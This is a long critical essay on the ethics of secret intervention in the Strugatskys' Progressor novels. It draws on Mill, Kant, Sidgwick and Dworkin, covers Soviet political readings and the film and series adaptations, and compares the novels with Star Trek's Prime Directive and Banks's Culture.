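An invented example helps to show how accurate a forecast needs to be. Suppose Earth can stage a coup against a tyrant. If the coup succeeds, it will save 10,000 lives. If it fails, reprisals and civil war will cost 40,000. Writing *p* for the chance of success, the expected number of lives saved is

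10,000*p* − 40,000(1 − *p*) = 50,000*p* − 40,000.

This equals zero when *p* is 0.8. Counting only lives, the coup is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 80%, and each percentage point above or below that changes the expected number of lives saved by 500.

Planners who put the chance at 85% will expect to save 2,500 people. If the true chance is 75%, they should expect to lose 2,500. Ten points is a small error to make about the politics of another planet, and the planners might never discover it, because a coup with a 75% chance will probably succeed and leave them believing their method was sound.

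Errors in the other direction also lose lives. If the true chance is 85% and cautious planners put it at 75%, they stay at home and give up the same 2,500 expected lives. The two kinds of error are no longer equivalent, though, when several people can each act alone. Suppose the true chance is 75%, and ten observers make independent estimates, each equally likely to be 65% or 85%. Their average will usually be close to the truth. But if each may act on his own estimate, the chance that at least one will estimate 85% and go ahead is over 99.9%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Orlovsky, Rosenblum and Tafnat all acted alone. The Institute therefore has a good reason to forbid lone uprisings even if its theory of history is wrong.

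Secrecy makes the forecasts worse because it limits whom the planners can ask. Suppose they put the chance of success at 80%, where acting and staying at home look equally good. Somebody like Arata could tell them whether the chance is really 95% or 65%, which they consider equally likely. If he says 95%, they act and expect to save 7,500 lives. If he says 65%, they stay at home. Asking him therefore saves an average of 3,750 lives. It is still worth doing if word gets out, as long as the leak lowers the chance of success by less than fifteen points.

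A defender of the Progressors can reply that they should stop trying to forecast centuries and stick to actions where a mistake would do little harm. Budach was probably going to burn at the stake anyway, so a failed rescue would have risked little beyond Rumata's safety, and even a poor chance of success justified the attempt. A general ban makes more sense where failure would be a catastrophe and nobody can tell the good opportunities from the bad. Dworkin makes the same point about governments, arguing that someone who judges rules by their consequences should not allow paternalism in exceptional cases if officials cannot recognize those cases.

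### 3. Power over that society will not corrupt them

Kornei is the best evidence for this premise. He has complete power over a boy who is pointing a rifle at him, and he lets the boy go. Rumata counts most against it, because he arrives as a gentle historian and ends up cutting his way through a city.

Šindelář ends his study by warning that attempts to civilize "barbarians" often only barbarize the civilizers. Rumata fits this well, though power was only part of what changed him. He also lived for almost six years among people who settled arguments with swords, which might have coarsened him even if he had held no power.

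Earth could answer that it doesn't depend on its agents being incorruptible. It conditions them, watches some of them through transmitters, and recalls them when they break down. It removed Tafnat from his throne within two months. These are real safeguards, and most actual governments would be better if outsiders could remove a self-appointed king so quickly.

But everyone who checks the agents comes from Earth and shares their aims. Dworkin describes experiments by Craig Fox and David Tannenbaum on "nudges", which steer people's choices without forbidding any of them. In almost every case, respondents on the left and right supported a nudge when the example served their own side's cause and opposed it when it served the other side's. A committee of communists on Earth is likely to be similarly lenient about methods that lead towards communism.

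Mill recalls that people once tried to limit their rulers' power and later wanted rulers who were "revocable at their pleasure". Nobody on Saraksh can remove Sikorski from his role as Earth's agent, because nobody there knows he has it. He takes nothing for himself, so he isn't corrupt in the usual sense, but over the years he seems to acquire the habit of deciding alone. Back on Earth, he shoots Abalkin on a suspicion he never confirms.

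### 4. The people would refuse or misunderstand, so secrecy is needed

The best support for this premise comes from Saraksh, where people send Maxim for psychiatric treatment when he tells them he comes from another world. Šindelář adds that agents also hide because they expect hostility towards foreigners. The mutants in the planet's south are the strongest counterexample. Maxim tells them openly what he wants, and they understand him but turn him down for good reasons.

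Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge helps with the problem of misunderstanding. In Dworkin's version, the man speaks only Japanese and nobody can warn him. A "soft" paternalist would hold him back only until somebody finds out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, they must let him. The permission to stop him lasts only as long as the language problem, so people who rely on it ought to be looking for an interpreter. The observers have been on Rumata's planet for 22 years and have made very little effort to explain themselves.

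Immanuel Kant's publicity test, from "Toward Perpetual Peace" (1795), applies to plans that people would refuse if they knew about them. An action that affects other people's rights is wrong, he wrote, if the person doing it could not announce the principle behind it without defeating his own purpose. If everyone would oppose a plan as soon as they heard of it, Kant thought, it must be because the plan threatens everyone with injustice.

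The test is awkward for a Progressor, but it also seems to condemn too much. Rumata could not tell Reba that he was hiding poets in his house. Kant used the test to argue that rebellion is always wrong, because rebels cannot declare their intentions in advance, and this would put Arata in the wrong and protect Reba. A better test would be whether the general policy, rather than each operation, could survive being known to the people it is supposed to help. A police force can tell the public that it uses undercover officers without naming them. The scholars of Arkanar would probably welcome a policy of smuggling them out, but the people of Giganda might have objected strongly to a policy of abolishing their countries.

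Kant also warned that a plan can pass the test and still be unjust, because somebody with overwhelming power doesn't need to hide. People from Earth could land on Rumata's planet, explain everything, and then do whatever they liked. Openness would let the inhabitants object, but they would also need some way to change the plan.

In "A Theory of Justice" (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own place in it, and he required principles that everyone would know and could accept as public rules. He also allowed some paternalism, but only if we can argue that the person will agree with our decision once he develops or recovers his powers of reason. By this standard, Kornei was right to have the unconscious Gag treated. The standard gives much less support to what Earth did to Gag's country, which still horrified Gag after he recovered.

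Some evidence also suggests that influence can work even when people know about it. Dworkin cites a 2014 study of choices about end-of-life care, in which patients tended to accept whichever option was the default. Telling them that somebody had chosen the default because defaults usually work did not weaken the effect. Filling in a hospital form is very different from taking part in a revolution, but planners who assume that people will resist any influence they know about should at least test that assumption.

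The most serious defence of secrecy comes from Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian who held that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall. In "The Methods of Ethics" (1874), he argued that it can be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to do openly, because an open act has extra effects. Other people may, for instance, copy it in the wrong circumstances or lose respect for a useful rule. If Rumata publicly offered gold for every scholar delivered to him alive, many people would start hunting scholars. Quietly bribing one gangster encourages less of this, though still some.

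Sidgwick concluded that the doctrine should also be kept fairly secret, since most people would misuse it. He added that these puzzles would not arise in an ideal community of enlightened utilitarians. The Strugatskys' Earth is supposed to be something like that community, yet it has Progressors, whose job is to steer other civilizations in secret.

Bernard Williams attacked this position in the 1980s and called it "Government House utilitarianism", after the residence of a colonial governor. A small elite knows the real reasons for the rules, and everybody else lives under them without knowing why. Williams thought this showed indifference to the value of a society whose members can understand how it works. He also argued that the same division would appear inside a single person. Someone who regards his loyalties as devices for producing good results must also feel them sincerely for them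 to work, and Williams doubted that anybody could keep the two attitudes apart for long. Rumata has to do something similar when he grits his teeth and reminds himself that he is a god in disguise, and he doesn't manage it reliably.

Sidgwick could accept the charge of elitism and ask how many people Williams would let die to avoid it. Williams's objection is most persuasive to people who already think being deceived is bad in itself. But Sidgwick's defence has a weakness even on its own terms, because it depends on the secret holding and the elite being right. Reba saw through Rumata, and the invented coup suggests how many people may die because an elite has nobody outside it to consult.

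### 5. The suffering prevented outweighs the self-rule lost

If the Wanderers did rescue the people of Hope, that case supports this premise best, because people who die in their teens have little self-rule to lose. Sikorski's work on Saraksh weakens it most, because the public there had no say in the country's future and still suffered a war that ended in a nuclear explosion.

Whether secret help is justified depends partly on what counts as a benefit. Dworkin points out that if a person's good consists only of health, income and a long life, whether interference makes him better off is a factual question. If his good also includes making his own decisions, the interference itself does him some harm, however well it turns out. Mill thought a man's way of arranging his life was best "because it is his own mode".

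Mill, in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), makes a more practical argument for self-rule. He argues that one country should generally not help the people of another overthrow a native tyrant. If people do not love liberty enough to win it from their own rulers, the liberty they get from foreigners will have "nothing real, nothing permanent", and some general or group of conspirators will soon take it away. People also learn through the struggle to value freedom and to make sacrifices for one another.

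Arata's complaint that he fights less hard when he expects a god to join in supports Mill. But West Germany and Japan acquired their post-war constitutions under foreign occupation, and both have lasted, though Mill did allow a country that had won a defensive war against a despot to insist on a different ruler. Mill also confuses the love of liberty with the ability to win a battle in his test. Arata's twenty thousand peasants were willing to face danger, but five thousand imperial guards destroyed them.

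Mill accepts this last point when the tyrant has foreign support. Outside help then restores a balance that the foreign backer has upset, and he calls intervention to enforce non-intervention "always rightful, always moral, if not always prudent". By this reasoning, Earth would have a stronger case for keeping the Holy Order's army out of Arkanar than for removing Reba beforehand. Nobody in the novel considers keeping the army out, largely because the observers notice the Order too late.

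Mill does not extend any of this to "barbarians", who in his view have no rights as a nation except to treatment that will prepare them to become one. His contemporary Richard Cobden argued in *Nonintervention* that no state may interfere by force in another's domestic affairs without its consent, even to do it good. Cobden's rule is easier to apply and harder to abuse, but in Arkanar it would require the consent of Don Reba's state.

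A Progressor's best reply, then, is that self-rule belongs to the people and not to whoever governs them. Kira has no more say in Reba's Arkanar than she would in one run by Earth, so taking power from a tyrant may not take any self-rule from the public. This is a good answer about the tyrant, but whoever removes him must then hand the power to somebody. Secret agents are poorly placed to do this, because people cannot take over decisions they don't know anyone is making. Maxim has the best claim to have given self-rule back, because destroying the towers let millions of people think for themselves, whatever harm it also caused.

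### Letting it happen

Doing nothing also needs to be justified, even though an observer could find several excuses for it in the objections above. Mill wrote that the decision not to intervene is sometimes "fully as questionable" as the decision to intervene. His example was the Hungarian rising against Austria, which Russia helped to crush in 1849. He thought Britain and France together could have kept the Russians out. Standing aside did not spare them a war with Russia, which they fought five years later without Hungary as an ally.

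The observers in Arkanar have less excuse than Britain had. They know about the killings in detail because Rumata's transmitter shows them to historians on Earth. The Institute has helicopters and a gas that can put a whole city to sleep, and its own country is in no danger. Šindelář reckons that for each person the observers save, dozens or even hundreds of others die.

Reba and his men do the killing, and they deserve more blame for it than anyone who watches, but blaming them does not make the watchers any less responsible. If a man pushes a child into a river while a strong swimmer stands on the bank taking notes, the child's parents can reasonably be angry with both of them.

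Gautam Bhatia's review in Strange Horizons describes how the theory of history helps the observers avoid such thoughts. If feudalism has to run its course, Reba's soldiers are hardly to blame for behaving as feudal soldiers do. Rumata tells himself this, but Bhatia finds the excuse unconvincing and thinks Rumata does too. The theory also leaves Rumata with a heavier burden, since he has the choice that it denies to everyone around him.

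Rumata makes a similar accusation against the scholars. In a speech that Gerhard quotes, he asks Budach why the people who hold all the knowledge are so passive, and why they separate the pursuit of knowledge from the struggle against evil. Budach has just come out of a cell and had very little power to fight anything, so it would have been fairer to ask the historians on Earth.

Withholding help can also be paternalistic. Dworkin's definition covers omissions, although he admits it is hard to say when an omission interferes with somebody's liberty. If Earth withholds a medicine because it thinks the patients ought to develop their own, and doesn't tell them the medicine exists, it has decided what is good for them and kept them from disagreeing. Withholding the medicine because it is scarce would not be paternalistic.

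This kind of inaction is just as hard to defend under the publicity test. The people of Arkanar never blame the Institute for letting Reba continue, because they don't know it could have stopped him. If the Institute announced its policy, it would have to explain to them why it used the gas only after one of its own men had lost control.

An intervention to stop a massacre doesn't need all five premises. The observers would have to be confident that the killing will go on, that they can stop it, and that trying will probably not make things worse. They don't need a theory of feudalism for the first, and they could discuss the other two together. A majority might still vote against kidnapping Reba because they feared the chaos Rumata predicted. That decision would be defensible if they had weighed that risk against the number of people Reba was likely to kill, but Rumata and Kondor never try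 to estimate that number.

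## Political readings: exported revolution, Soviet intellectuals and colonial rule

The Strugatskys' Soviet readers lived in a country that had tried to carry revolution to its neighbours, had murdered many of its own scholars, and was sending advisers to poorer parts of the world. Critics have connected the Progressors with all three, but they disagree about whom the agents from Earth resemble most.

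### Exported revolution

The Bolsheviks expected their 1917 revolution to spread. Dziuba recalls that in March 1920 Lenin hoped to march west with a revolutionary German government. Poland lay in the way, and the Poles beat the Red Army outside Warsaw that summer. Lenin then relied on the Communist International, an organisation of foreign communist parties, to bring down capitalist states from within.

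Soviet writers depicted both methods on other planets. In Alexei Tolstoy's "Aelita" (1923), a former soldier named Gusev lands on Mars and soon wants the Martians to sign a paper asking to join the Russian republic. He fights in a workers' rising, but it fails and he has to flee. In the first two volumes of Sergei Snegov's "Humans as Gods" (1966 and 1968), communist Earth sends 300 giant star cruisers against a xenophobic race, defeats it and makes it disarm.

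Ivan Yefremov's "The Bull's Hour" (1968) comes closer to the Strugatskys' subject. A ship from Earth reaches Tormance, a ruined planet ruled by a few oligarchs, who refuse it permission to land until the crew threatens them. The crew claims to be harmlessly collecting information, but shows films about happy life on Earth to a growing network of conspirators. It also gives the rebels, who fear informers, a device that erases recent memories. When the rulers object to the films, the ship's captain answers that a league of civilizations overthrows any government that denies its citizens knowledge. Dziuba suspects that she may have made this up on the spot. A century later, the regime has fallen, after the underground murdered many of the regime's supporters, and the planet is modeling itself on Earth.

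Dziuba thinks that Yefremov, probably without meaning to, reproduced the reasoning of Soviet leaders, who said that nobody should meddle in other people's lives and then meddled to defend values they did not observe at home. The complaint is fair to Yefremov's book, where the meddling works and hardly anybody from Earth doubts it. It is less fair to the Strugatskys, whose survey crews have orders to leave at once and remove every trace of their visit if they find signs of intelligent life. The professionals who take over from them have plenty of doubts about meddling.

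Giganda is the best evidence that the Strugatskys were also writing about exported revolution. Gag sees some of the preparations at Kornei's house, where visitors come and go by starship and men in costume get ready to infiltrate the high command of both armies. He reads files on how his country's leaders make policy and what they do for fun, and learns that the marshal of Her Highness's court works for Kornei. Then the soldiers on both sides throw down their weapons and go home. The duke flees abroad, and mutinous troops kill the emperor.

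The events on Giganda look a lot like those in Russia in 1917, when soldiers left the front in huge numbers. A foreign power helped in Russia too, when Germany let Lenin cross its territory by train in the hope that he would take Russia out of the war. Soviet schools taught that the people had made the revolution. The soldiers on Giganda seem to have believed the same about their own actions, although a historian had been arranging events from his house on another planet.

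Dziuba also objects to how Rumata thinks about the people of Arkanar. He quotes a passage in which Rumata reflects that nearly all of them are not yet people in the modern sense but blanks, from which centuries of bloody history will one day carve a proud and free human being. Dziuba concludes that Rumata considers them subhuman. This leaves out Rumata's shame at such thoughts and his belief that their descendants will be his equals, though the difference might not matter much to people living in Arkanar now, since that equality is centuries away.

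In Strange Horizons, Gautam Bhatia calls the allegory in "Hard to Be a God" unmistakable, though he notes that the brothers wrote the novel four years before Soviet tanks entered Prague. They could not have had Prague in mind, but they could remember the tanks in Budapest in 1956. The comparison is also a poor match because the novel's observers work in secret, while tanks are visible to everyone.

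The KGB agents who went to Prague before the tanks are a better match. *The Mitrokhin Archive* (1999), by the historian Christopher Andrew and the former KGB archivist Vasili Mitrokhin, describes how the KGB sent agents into Czechoslovakia in 1968, disguised as Western tourists, journalists and business people, to get close to the reformers and help discredit them. The KGB called such missions PROGRESS operations, apparently by coincidence, since the Strugatskys' word did not appear in print for another decade. Unlike Earth's observers, these agents were trying to stop a change that many local people wanted.

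The Leningrad director Aleksei German was preparing a film of the novel in 1968, but the authorities dropped the project after the invasion. A scene in which a foreign army marches into a city on the pretext of restoring order had become embarrassing. That army belongs to the Holy Order, so anyone who reads the book with Prague in mind can more easily identify the Soviet Union with the villains than with Earth.

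### The intellectual in disguise

Much else in Arkanar was familiar to Soviet readers from home. Gerhard links Reba's accusation that doctors tried to poison the king to the Doctors' Plot of 1953, when the police arrested and tortured prominent Jewish doctors accused of planning to kill Stalin. She also recognises Soviet life in the propaganda plays at court, and even in the paperwork Rumata needs to get Budach out of prison. If Arkanar represents the Soviet Union, Rumata resembles a Soviet intellectual, since he is a modern, educated man who lives there and has to hide what he thinks.

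The literary scholar Ilya Kukulin, whom Gerhard cites, places the novel within what he calls "alternative social blueprinting", in which educated people during the Thaw worked out, mostly through art and literature, how their society might be organised differently. In Kukulin's definition, a Progressor uses political agreements and other covert actions to start change "in the right direction" and to rescue both intellectuals and ordinary people. A Soviet editor could do something similar on a small scale by slipping a risky story into a magazine or finding work for a colleague who had lost his job, without revealing his reasons.

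Scientists had particular reason to like the comparison. According to Barrón Ruiz de la Cuesta's *Los hermanos Strugatski* (2024), the public saw scientists as the most honourable representatives of the Soviet system, because they were prominent but took no part in politics. He regards the brothers as spokesmen for this group, who believed in communist ideals and opposed Stalinism. He also reports a view that the novels present a few exceptional people as the only hope against an uncertain future. Highly educated readers who thought little of their superiors could easily count themselves among those few.

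The critic Mark Lipovetsky finds this a little too convenient. In a 2015 article on what he calls the Progressor complex, which Gerhard quotes, he writes that intellectuals of the 1960s recognised in the Progressors "charming metaphors of their own socio-cultural situation". They pictured themselves as modern people trying to improve the culturally empty society around them.

The novel also offered Soviet intellectuals a less appealing role, that of Arkanar's own intellectuals, such as Father Gauk, the shopkeeper and poet whom the greys hang in a doorway. Gerhard says that these persecuted scholars represent the Soviet intelligentsia, and she also accepts Lipovetsky's point that the Progressor does. Both comparisons have some merit, but an engineer in Leningrad, with no gold, no helicopter and no other planet to return to, was in a position much closer to Gauk's. By identifying with Rumata,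 the engineer could feel that he came from somewhere better and was not responsible for the country he lived in.

Rumata encourages the confusion because he feels he belongs with the scholars. At one point he decides that he is no god to them but "a brother, helping a brother", and that he will kill Reba for murdering his brothers. The moment is one of the warmest in the book, but the brothers he means are people who read, and he doesn't feel the same about Kikus the blacksmith or the crowds in the street.

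The flattery may have done some good. Someone who sees himself as a citizen of a decent future may be slower to sign a denunciation, and Brodsky's banishment showed that Soviet writers were in real danger. But the flattery also did harm by suggesting that everybody else was still in the Middle Ages. If that were true, there would be little point in arguing with them or asking what they wanted, and one could only protect the few who already agreed and wait.

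### Colonizing one's own country

Lipovetsky (2013), in *Clarifying Positions*, takes the criticism further using the historian Alexander Etkind's idea of "internal colonization". Etkind argues that Russia's rulers treated their own peasants much as other empires treated people overseas, as a strange population to be governed and civilised. Rulers and peasants often shared a language and a religion, so the distance between them was mainly cultural. Lipovetsky thinks that the Soviet intelligentsia adopted this attitude and that the Progressor expresses it. Science fiction suited this outlook well because a writer could portray less educated people as inhabitants of another planet.

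In his account, the Progressor looks down on both the local rulers, whom he sees as savages in better clothes, and the masses, whom he sees as their willing accomplices. Neither group does much, so the story moves only when the man from Earth acts. This reading fits the crowds in Arkanar but not the main characters there. Arata was leading revolts before Rumata rescued him, and Reba outwits Rumata twice in two days.

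"The Snail on the Slope", which the brothers wrote in the mid-1960s, is better evidence for him. A Directorate runs a huge forest that it does not understand and is tearing up with machines. Candide, whose helicopter crashed deep in the forest, lives there with some rather dim and helpless villagers who nursed him back to health and gave him a house and a wife. He then meets the forest's real masters, a community of women who can create and kill living things by will alone. They have no use for men, and his knowledge does not impress them.

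Boris Strugatsky wrote that historical truth was on the side of these arrogant women, while Candide's sympathy was entirely with the villagers. He asked what a civilised person should do when he understands where progress is heading and cannot stomach it. Lipovetsky has a less noble explanation for Candide's choice. Candide can still be the advanced one among the villagers, but the women are so far ahead of him that he would be the native among them. That may be part of the reason, but the women's progress is also destroying the villages of people who saved his life, and he would have good reason to refuse the women even if they had admired him.

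Lipovetsky is more convincing on "Beetle in the Anthill". He compares it with what Hannah Arendt called the boomerang effect, in which imperial powers bring home the methods of coercion they used in their colonies. Sikorski spent years in disguise among the rulers of Saraksh, where people shot suspected enemies. Back on Earth, he likewise shoots Abalkin without a trial. He acts like a colonial official because he fears that the Wanderers will colonize Earth.

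Boris's plan for the unwritten sequel contains a darker hint of the same kind. He summed up the Island Empire, which sorts its citizens into three circles, with the principle "to each his own". The Nazis put those words, in German, on the gate of Buchenwald.

Lipovetsky finds that the outlook behind the Progressors remained important in Russian culture after 1991, though its role became mainly conservative. Popular novelists such as Victor Pelevin and Boris Akunin kept using similar characters, and liberals who had opposed the Communist Party in the 1980s still saw themselves in these figures. Barrón Ruiz de la Cuesta reports the view that the brothers' great popularity ended with the Soviet Union, whose problems they wrote about.

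One of those liberals, the economist Yegor Gaidar, was married to Arkady's daughter Maria. He freed most Russian prices in January 1992. His reforms resembled a Progressor's work in that a small group of experts quickly applied a theory about how societies pass from one stage to the next, and the public had to bear the consequences. But Gaidar acted openly, and Parliament fought him for most of the year. He was out of office by the end of it, whereas nobody in Arkanar could have opposed or removed the Institute.

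### Missionaries, aid workers and armed rescuers

Šindelář uses the word "Progressor" broadly, for anyone who tries to shake a society up and move it forward, which includes Peter the Great and Lenin. He considers the pattern typical of Russian history, in which stagnation alternates with sudden leaps forward. The definition seems too wide to be of much use, because Peter and Lenin were Russians who took power in Russia under their own political programmes and ruled openly.

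Šindelář thinks that people from richer countries who work in the Third World are a closer parallel. Critics often accuse such "missionaries" of being after raw materials or political influence. He says that even those who want nothing for themselves disturb the natural development of the society they work in and take away some of what makes it distinctive, often without meaning to. He extends the parallel to governments, since each superpower spent enormous sums during the Cold War on spreading its own idea of a better world. He sees the same impulse in later attempts to bring the "fruits of freedom" to peoples who have not tasted them.

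The novels are an unusual test of colonial rule because the Strugatskys removed the most common objection to it, that it exploits the colonized. Šindelář points out that the Noon Universe has no imperialism in the ordinary sense. Earth ships no gold home from Arkanar (Rumata manufactures it there and gives it away), and it settles no farmers on other people's land. Only the civilizing mission remains, which empire's defenders were proudest of and which Mill had in mind when he made his exception for "backward" societies. If that mission still goes wrong when the people carrying it out want nothing in return, then colonial rule had problems other than greed.

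Šindelář's worry about natural development is harder to accept. Societies have always borrowed from one another, and a village that gets a clean well from a foreign charity has not obviously lost its character. It matters more whether the villagers can refuse the well or complain when it breaks. A government can expel aid workers, who usually arrive under their own names, but Progressors have made sure that nobody can expel them.

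Secret help can also make people distrust open help. In 2011 the CIA organised a fake vaccination campaign in the Pakistani town of Abbottabad, hoping to get DNA from Osama bin Laden's family. The news made many Pakistanis more suspicious of genuine vaccinators. If people in Arkanar learned about the Institute, they might likewise distrust honest doctors from abroad.

Bhatia also suggests comparing the story with colonialism's civilizing mission and with recent debates about humanitarian intervention. These debates concern the "responsibility to protect", which UN member states accepted in 2005. Under this principle, if a government manifestly fails to protect its people from genocide or other mass atrocities, other states may intervene through the Security Council, by force if necessary. Bhatia thinks the story could take place anywhere, and prefers to read it as a good science fiction yarn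 rather than as an unsubtle attack on Soviet arrogance.

Reba's extermination of everyone who can read would be a plausible case for intervention. The main difference from the Progressors is that states have to argue for such an intervention in public and win a vote. That would answer some of the objections to the Progressors, but it would not have made Rumata's decision much easier. In 2011 the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya. Muammar Gaddafi's government fell within months, and armed groups then fought over the country for years. Rumata had predicted much the same for Arkanar when he stood by Gauk's body and considered killing Reba.

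### The films and the 2026 series

Film-makers who adapt "Hard to Be a God" have to decide what sort of place Rumata comes from, and their answers amount to political readings. The West German director Peter Fleischmann made the first version in 1989, as a co-production with a Soviet studio. His people of Earth have learned to control their emotions, and they watch the planet partly to study their own violent past. That motive gives them less excuse for watching people die than the novel's Institute historians have, who may be wrong but came to help.

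German finally began shooting his own version in 1999 and was still working on it when he died in 2013. His family completed it. The black-and-white film lasts almost three hours and is full of mud and spit. Lipovetsky observes that the royal palace looks no different from a pigsty, which makes rulers and ruled seem alike. A narrator explains at the start that the planet resembles Earth several centuries ago and that its Renaissance never really arrived.

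German's film is a serious challenge to the book. The Strugatskys gave Rumata a few people plainly worth saving and a clean, kind world to remember when he doubted himself. German shows almost nothing of Earth, and his scholars are nearly as filthy and foolish as the men who drown them in latrines. In the novel's epilogue Rumata, whose real name is Anton, is back on Earth among his childhood friends, but in the film he stays in Arkanar after the massacre. If he has no better world to go home to, he is just a strong man with cleaner habits, and his claim to know where history is going looks like vanity.

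German may have proved less than he intended, because he removed sympathetic characters like Budach and Kira or made them repulsive. Anyone would despair of a country without such people. But his film corrects a comfortable habit among the book's admirers, who like to see themselves as Rumata. Few viewers are likely to find that comparison flattering after watching it.

The newest version is a ten-part series that the Russian streaming platform Wink began releasing in September 2026. In *The Strugatsky brothers' Soviet sci-fi classic Hard to Be a God*, a review for the news site Meduza, the critic Anton Khitrov (2026) finds it funny that the series was funded by the Internet Development Institute, a state-backed body that also pays for war propaganda on the same platform. The series follows Rumata from his first days in Arkanar and adds characters and adventures. Khitrov thinks it leaves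 out the most important things, a coherent picture of the utopian future and the idea that science drives progress. He calls it "deeply apolitical", although a determined viewer can find a few lines of timid dissent.

The producers joke about German's film in the opening scenes, where an arrow kills an observer played by Leonid Yarmolnik, who was German's Rumata. Don Kondor, who is about to take charge of the new Rumata, whispers to the observer, "If only you knew who they replaced you with." Khitrov complains that the makers of the series ignore whatever is inconvenient in the novel, whereas German argued with it.

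Boris Strugatsky insisted that the novel was political commentary as well as an adventure. Khitrov places it among the works of a generation that attacked dictatorship from the left, or, as the actor Veniamin Smekhov put it, "fought Stalin with Lenin's help". Communist Earth let the brothers condemn Reba's police by the standards the Soviet state claimed as its own, and it gave readers something definite to disagree with. Without it, Rumata is a handsome foreigner with secret backing who has come to sort out a backward country, and viewers cannot judge whether the people who sent him are any better than Reba.

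A state-backed producer in 2026 might understandably prefer to avoid that question. In 2014 Russia sent soldiers without insignia into Crimea, and Vladimir Putin at first denied that they were Russian. A ten-episode series about who had sent the armed strangers, and by what right, would have been hard to keep apolitical.

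## Other answers in science fiction: Star Trek's ban and Banks's Culture

English-speaking readers are more likely to know the Progressors' problem from Star Trek or the Culture novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. In Star Trek, an American television series that began in 1966, starship crews have orders not to interfere with less developed societies. Banks's novels, published from 1987 to 2012, are about a rich civilization called the Culture, whose agents interfere all the time and usually think they have done well.

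The novelist Ken MacLeod, a friend of Banks, writes in an introduction to "Hard to Be a God", quoted by Strange Horizons, that the Noon Universe "anticipates" Star Trek and the Culture. The Strugatskys did come first, but "anticipates" doesn't mean that anyone borrowed from them. Star Trek's writers probably didn't know the novel when they invented their rule, because it had no English translation until 1973. Banks could have read it, and MacLeod would be well placed to know, since he knew Banks well enough to post Banks's *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994) online for him.

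Smus, in *Hard to Be a God by The Strugatskys*, credits the brothers with essentially inventing the dilemma, but part of it is older. In Viktor Saparin's "The Heavenly Kulu" (1958), a primitive tribe on Venus attacks scientists from Earth, who decide to speed up its development anyway. Khoruzhenko (2019), in *The Forced Happiness of Space Colonisation*, quotes one of the scientists reflecting, apparently untroubled, that they are in the position of gods and are more powerful than any gods the tribe may have.

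### Star Trek's Prime Directive

The crews belong to Starfleet, the exploration service of a union of planets called the Federation. In the episode "Bread and Circuses" (1968), the officers review the rule, known as the Prime Directive, which forbids them to identify themselves or their mission, interfere with the planet's social development, or mention space or other worlds. *Strange New Worlds 101*, a guide on the official Star Trek site, adds that the rule protects a culture that is "living and growing".

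That qualification goes back to "The Return of the Archons" (1967), in which Captain Kirk finds a computer controlling the minds of a whole population. When his first officer reminds him of the rule, Kirk says it covers only living, growing cultures. He then argues the computer into destroying itself. Maxim does much the same to the towers on Saraksh in a novel published two years later, but Kirk at least leaves a team of sociologists behind to help.

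Captain Picard, of the later series "The Next Generation", gives the main reason for the rule in "Symbiosis" (1988). He says history has proved again and again that interfering with a less developed civilization ends in disaster, however good the intentions. The Progressors believe they can predict what their help will do. Picard also makes a prediction, that the result will always be bad, which is at least as bold as anything the Institute's historians believe.

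One of his predecessors' cases supports him. In "Patterns of Force" (1968), John Gill, a Federation historian assigned to observe a planet, gives it a government modelled on Nazi Germany. He hopes for the efficiency without the cruelty, but the result is persecution and plans for genocide. Gill resembles Tafnat, the land-reform specialist who seized a throne near Arkanar, except that nobody removed Gill in time. The story is good evidence against letting lone historians take over governments, but it gives little reason not to send a doctor.

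Another defence of the rule is that it restrains the use of power. The Ethics Centre's *Why sometimes the right thing to do is nothing at all* treats Picard's crew as an example of ethical restraint, because they could use their power but choose not to on principle. The fan encyclopedia Memory Alpha opens its article on the rule with an earlier captain, Jonathan Archer, reminding himself that "we didn't come out here to play God".

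Archer says this in "Dear Doctor" (2002), which takes place before the rule exists. A people called the Valakians are dying of a genetic disease and have asked for help, a request the Progressors almost never receive. Archer's doctor finds a cure but believes that the Menk, a less advanced people on the same planet, will flourish only if the Valakians die out. Archer gives the Valakians something for their symptoms and withholds the cure. He has used a theory about evolution to decide which of two peoples should survive, which seems closer to playing God than handing over the cure would have been.

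### Thirty-eight hours on Boraal II

The rule did not always cover natural disasters. According to the gaming and criticism site The Alexandrian, the change came with "Pen Pals" (1989), in which Picard says that a species should die in a natural catastrophe because this is its natural development. The android officer Data has spent weeks talking by radio to a girl, Sarjenka, whose planet is breaking up. The senior officers argue about it in Picard's quarters. DeCandido, in *Star Trek: The Next Generation Rewatch* (2011), considers this quite possibly the best discussion of the rule in the franchise. Picard orders Data to break off contact. Then the officers hear the girl begging Data to answer, and they save her planet and erase her memory of him.

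In "Homeward" (1994), Nikolai Rozhenko, the Federation's observer on the planet Boraal II, sends a distress call. The planet is losing its atmosphere and will be uninhabitable in less than 38 hours. Nikolai has sheltered one village in caves and asks Picard to help him save it. Picard refuses, saying that the rule forbids it and that it isn't for them to decide that one group should live while the rest of the planet dies. The crew watches from orbit as the atmosphere disappears.

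But Nikolai has disobeyed and secretly brought the villagers aboard, putting them in a room that simulates their caves so they believe they are still at home. Picard reluctantly agrees to find them a new planet, and Nikolai leads them on a simulated journey until the ship arrives.

In "Space Mowgli", Earth's planners had almost the same plan for Panta, on a far larger scale, and the only problem they saw was that the new planet was already inhabited. Picard's position looks very weak by comparison, because a people that dies out cannot develop, naturally or otherwise. His point about choosing between groups is stronger, since Nikolai picked the village he knew, where his lover was expecting his child. But letting the villagers die would not have helped the other Boraalans.

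Picard could appeal to Dworkin's point about officials who cannot recognize the exceptions to a rule. That argument works for cases like Gill's, but on Boraal II the villagers will die within days if the ship does nothing, so a failed rescue could hardly leave them worse off.

The secrecy of the rescue leads to a death. Vorin, who keeps the village's chronicle, finds his way out of the simulation and into the starship. The doctors cannot erase his memory. Picard lets him choose between staying aboard and going back to his people with what he knows, and he kills himself. His death does not prove that such people cannot bear the truth, because he learned it alone and by accident, and the others never had a chance to show how they would have taken it.

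### The Culture keeps records

Banks's Culture has about thirty trillion people, most of them living on enormous artificial rings that orbit stars. They have no money or laws, and their work is hard to tell from a hobby. Artificial intelligences called Minds, far cleverer than any human, run the ships and habitats. Everybody can vote on questions that affect them, although Banks describes the humans aboard a starship as having a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (Jacobs, 2009) calls the Culture's philosophy liberalism on the largest possible scale.

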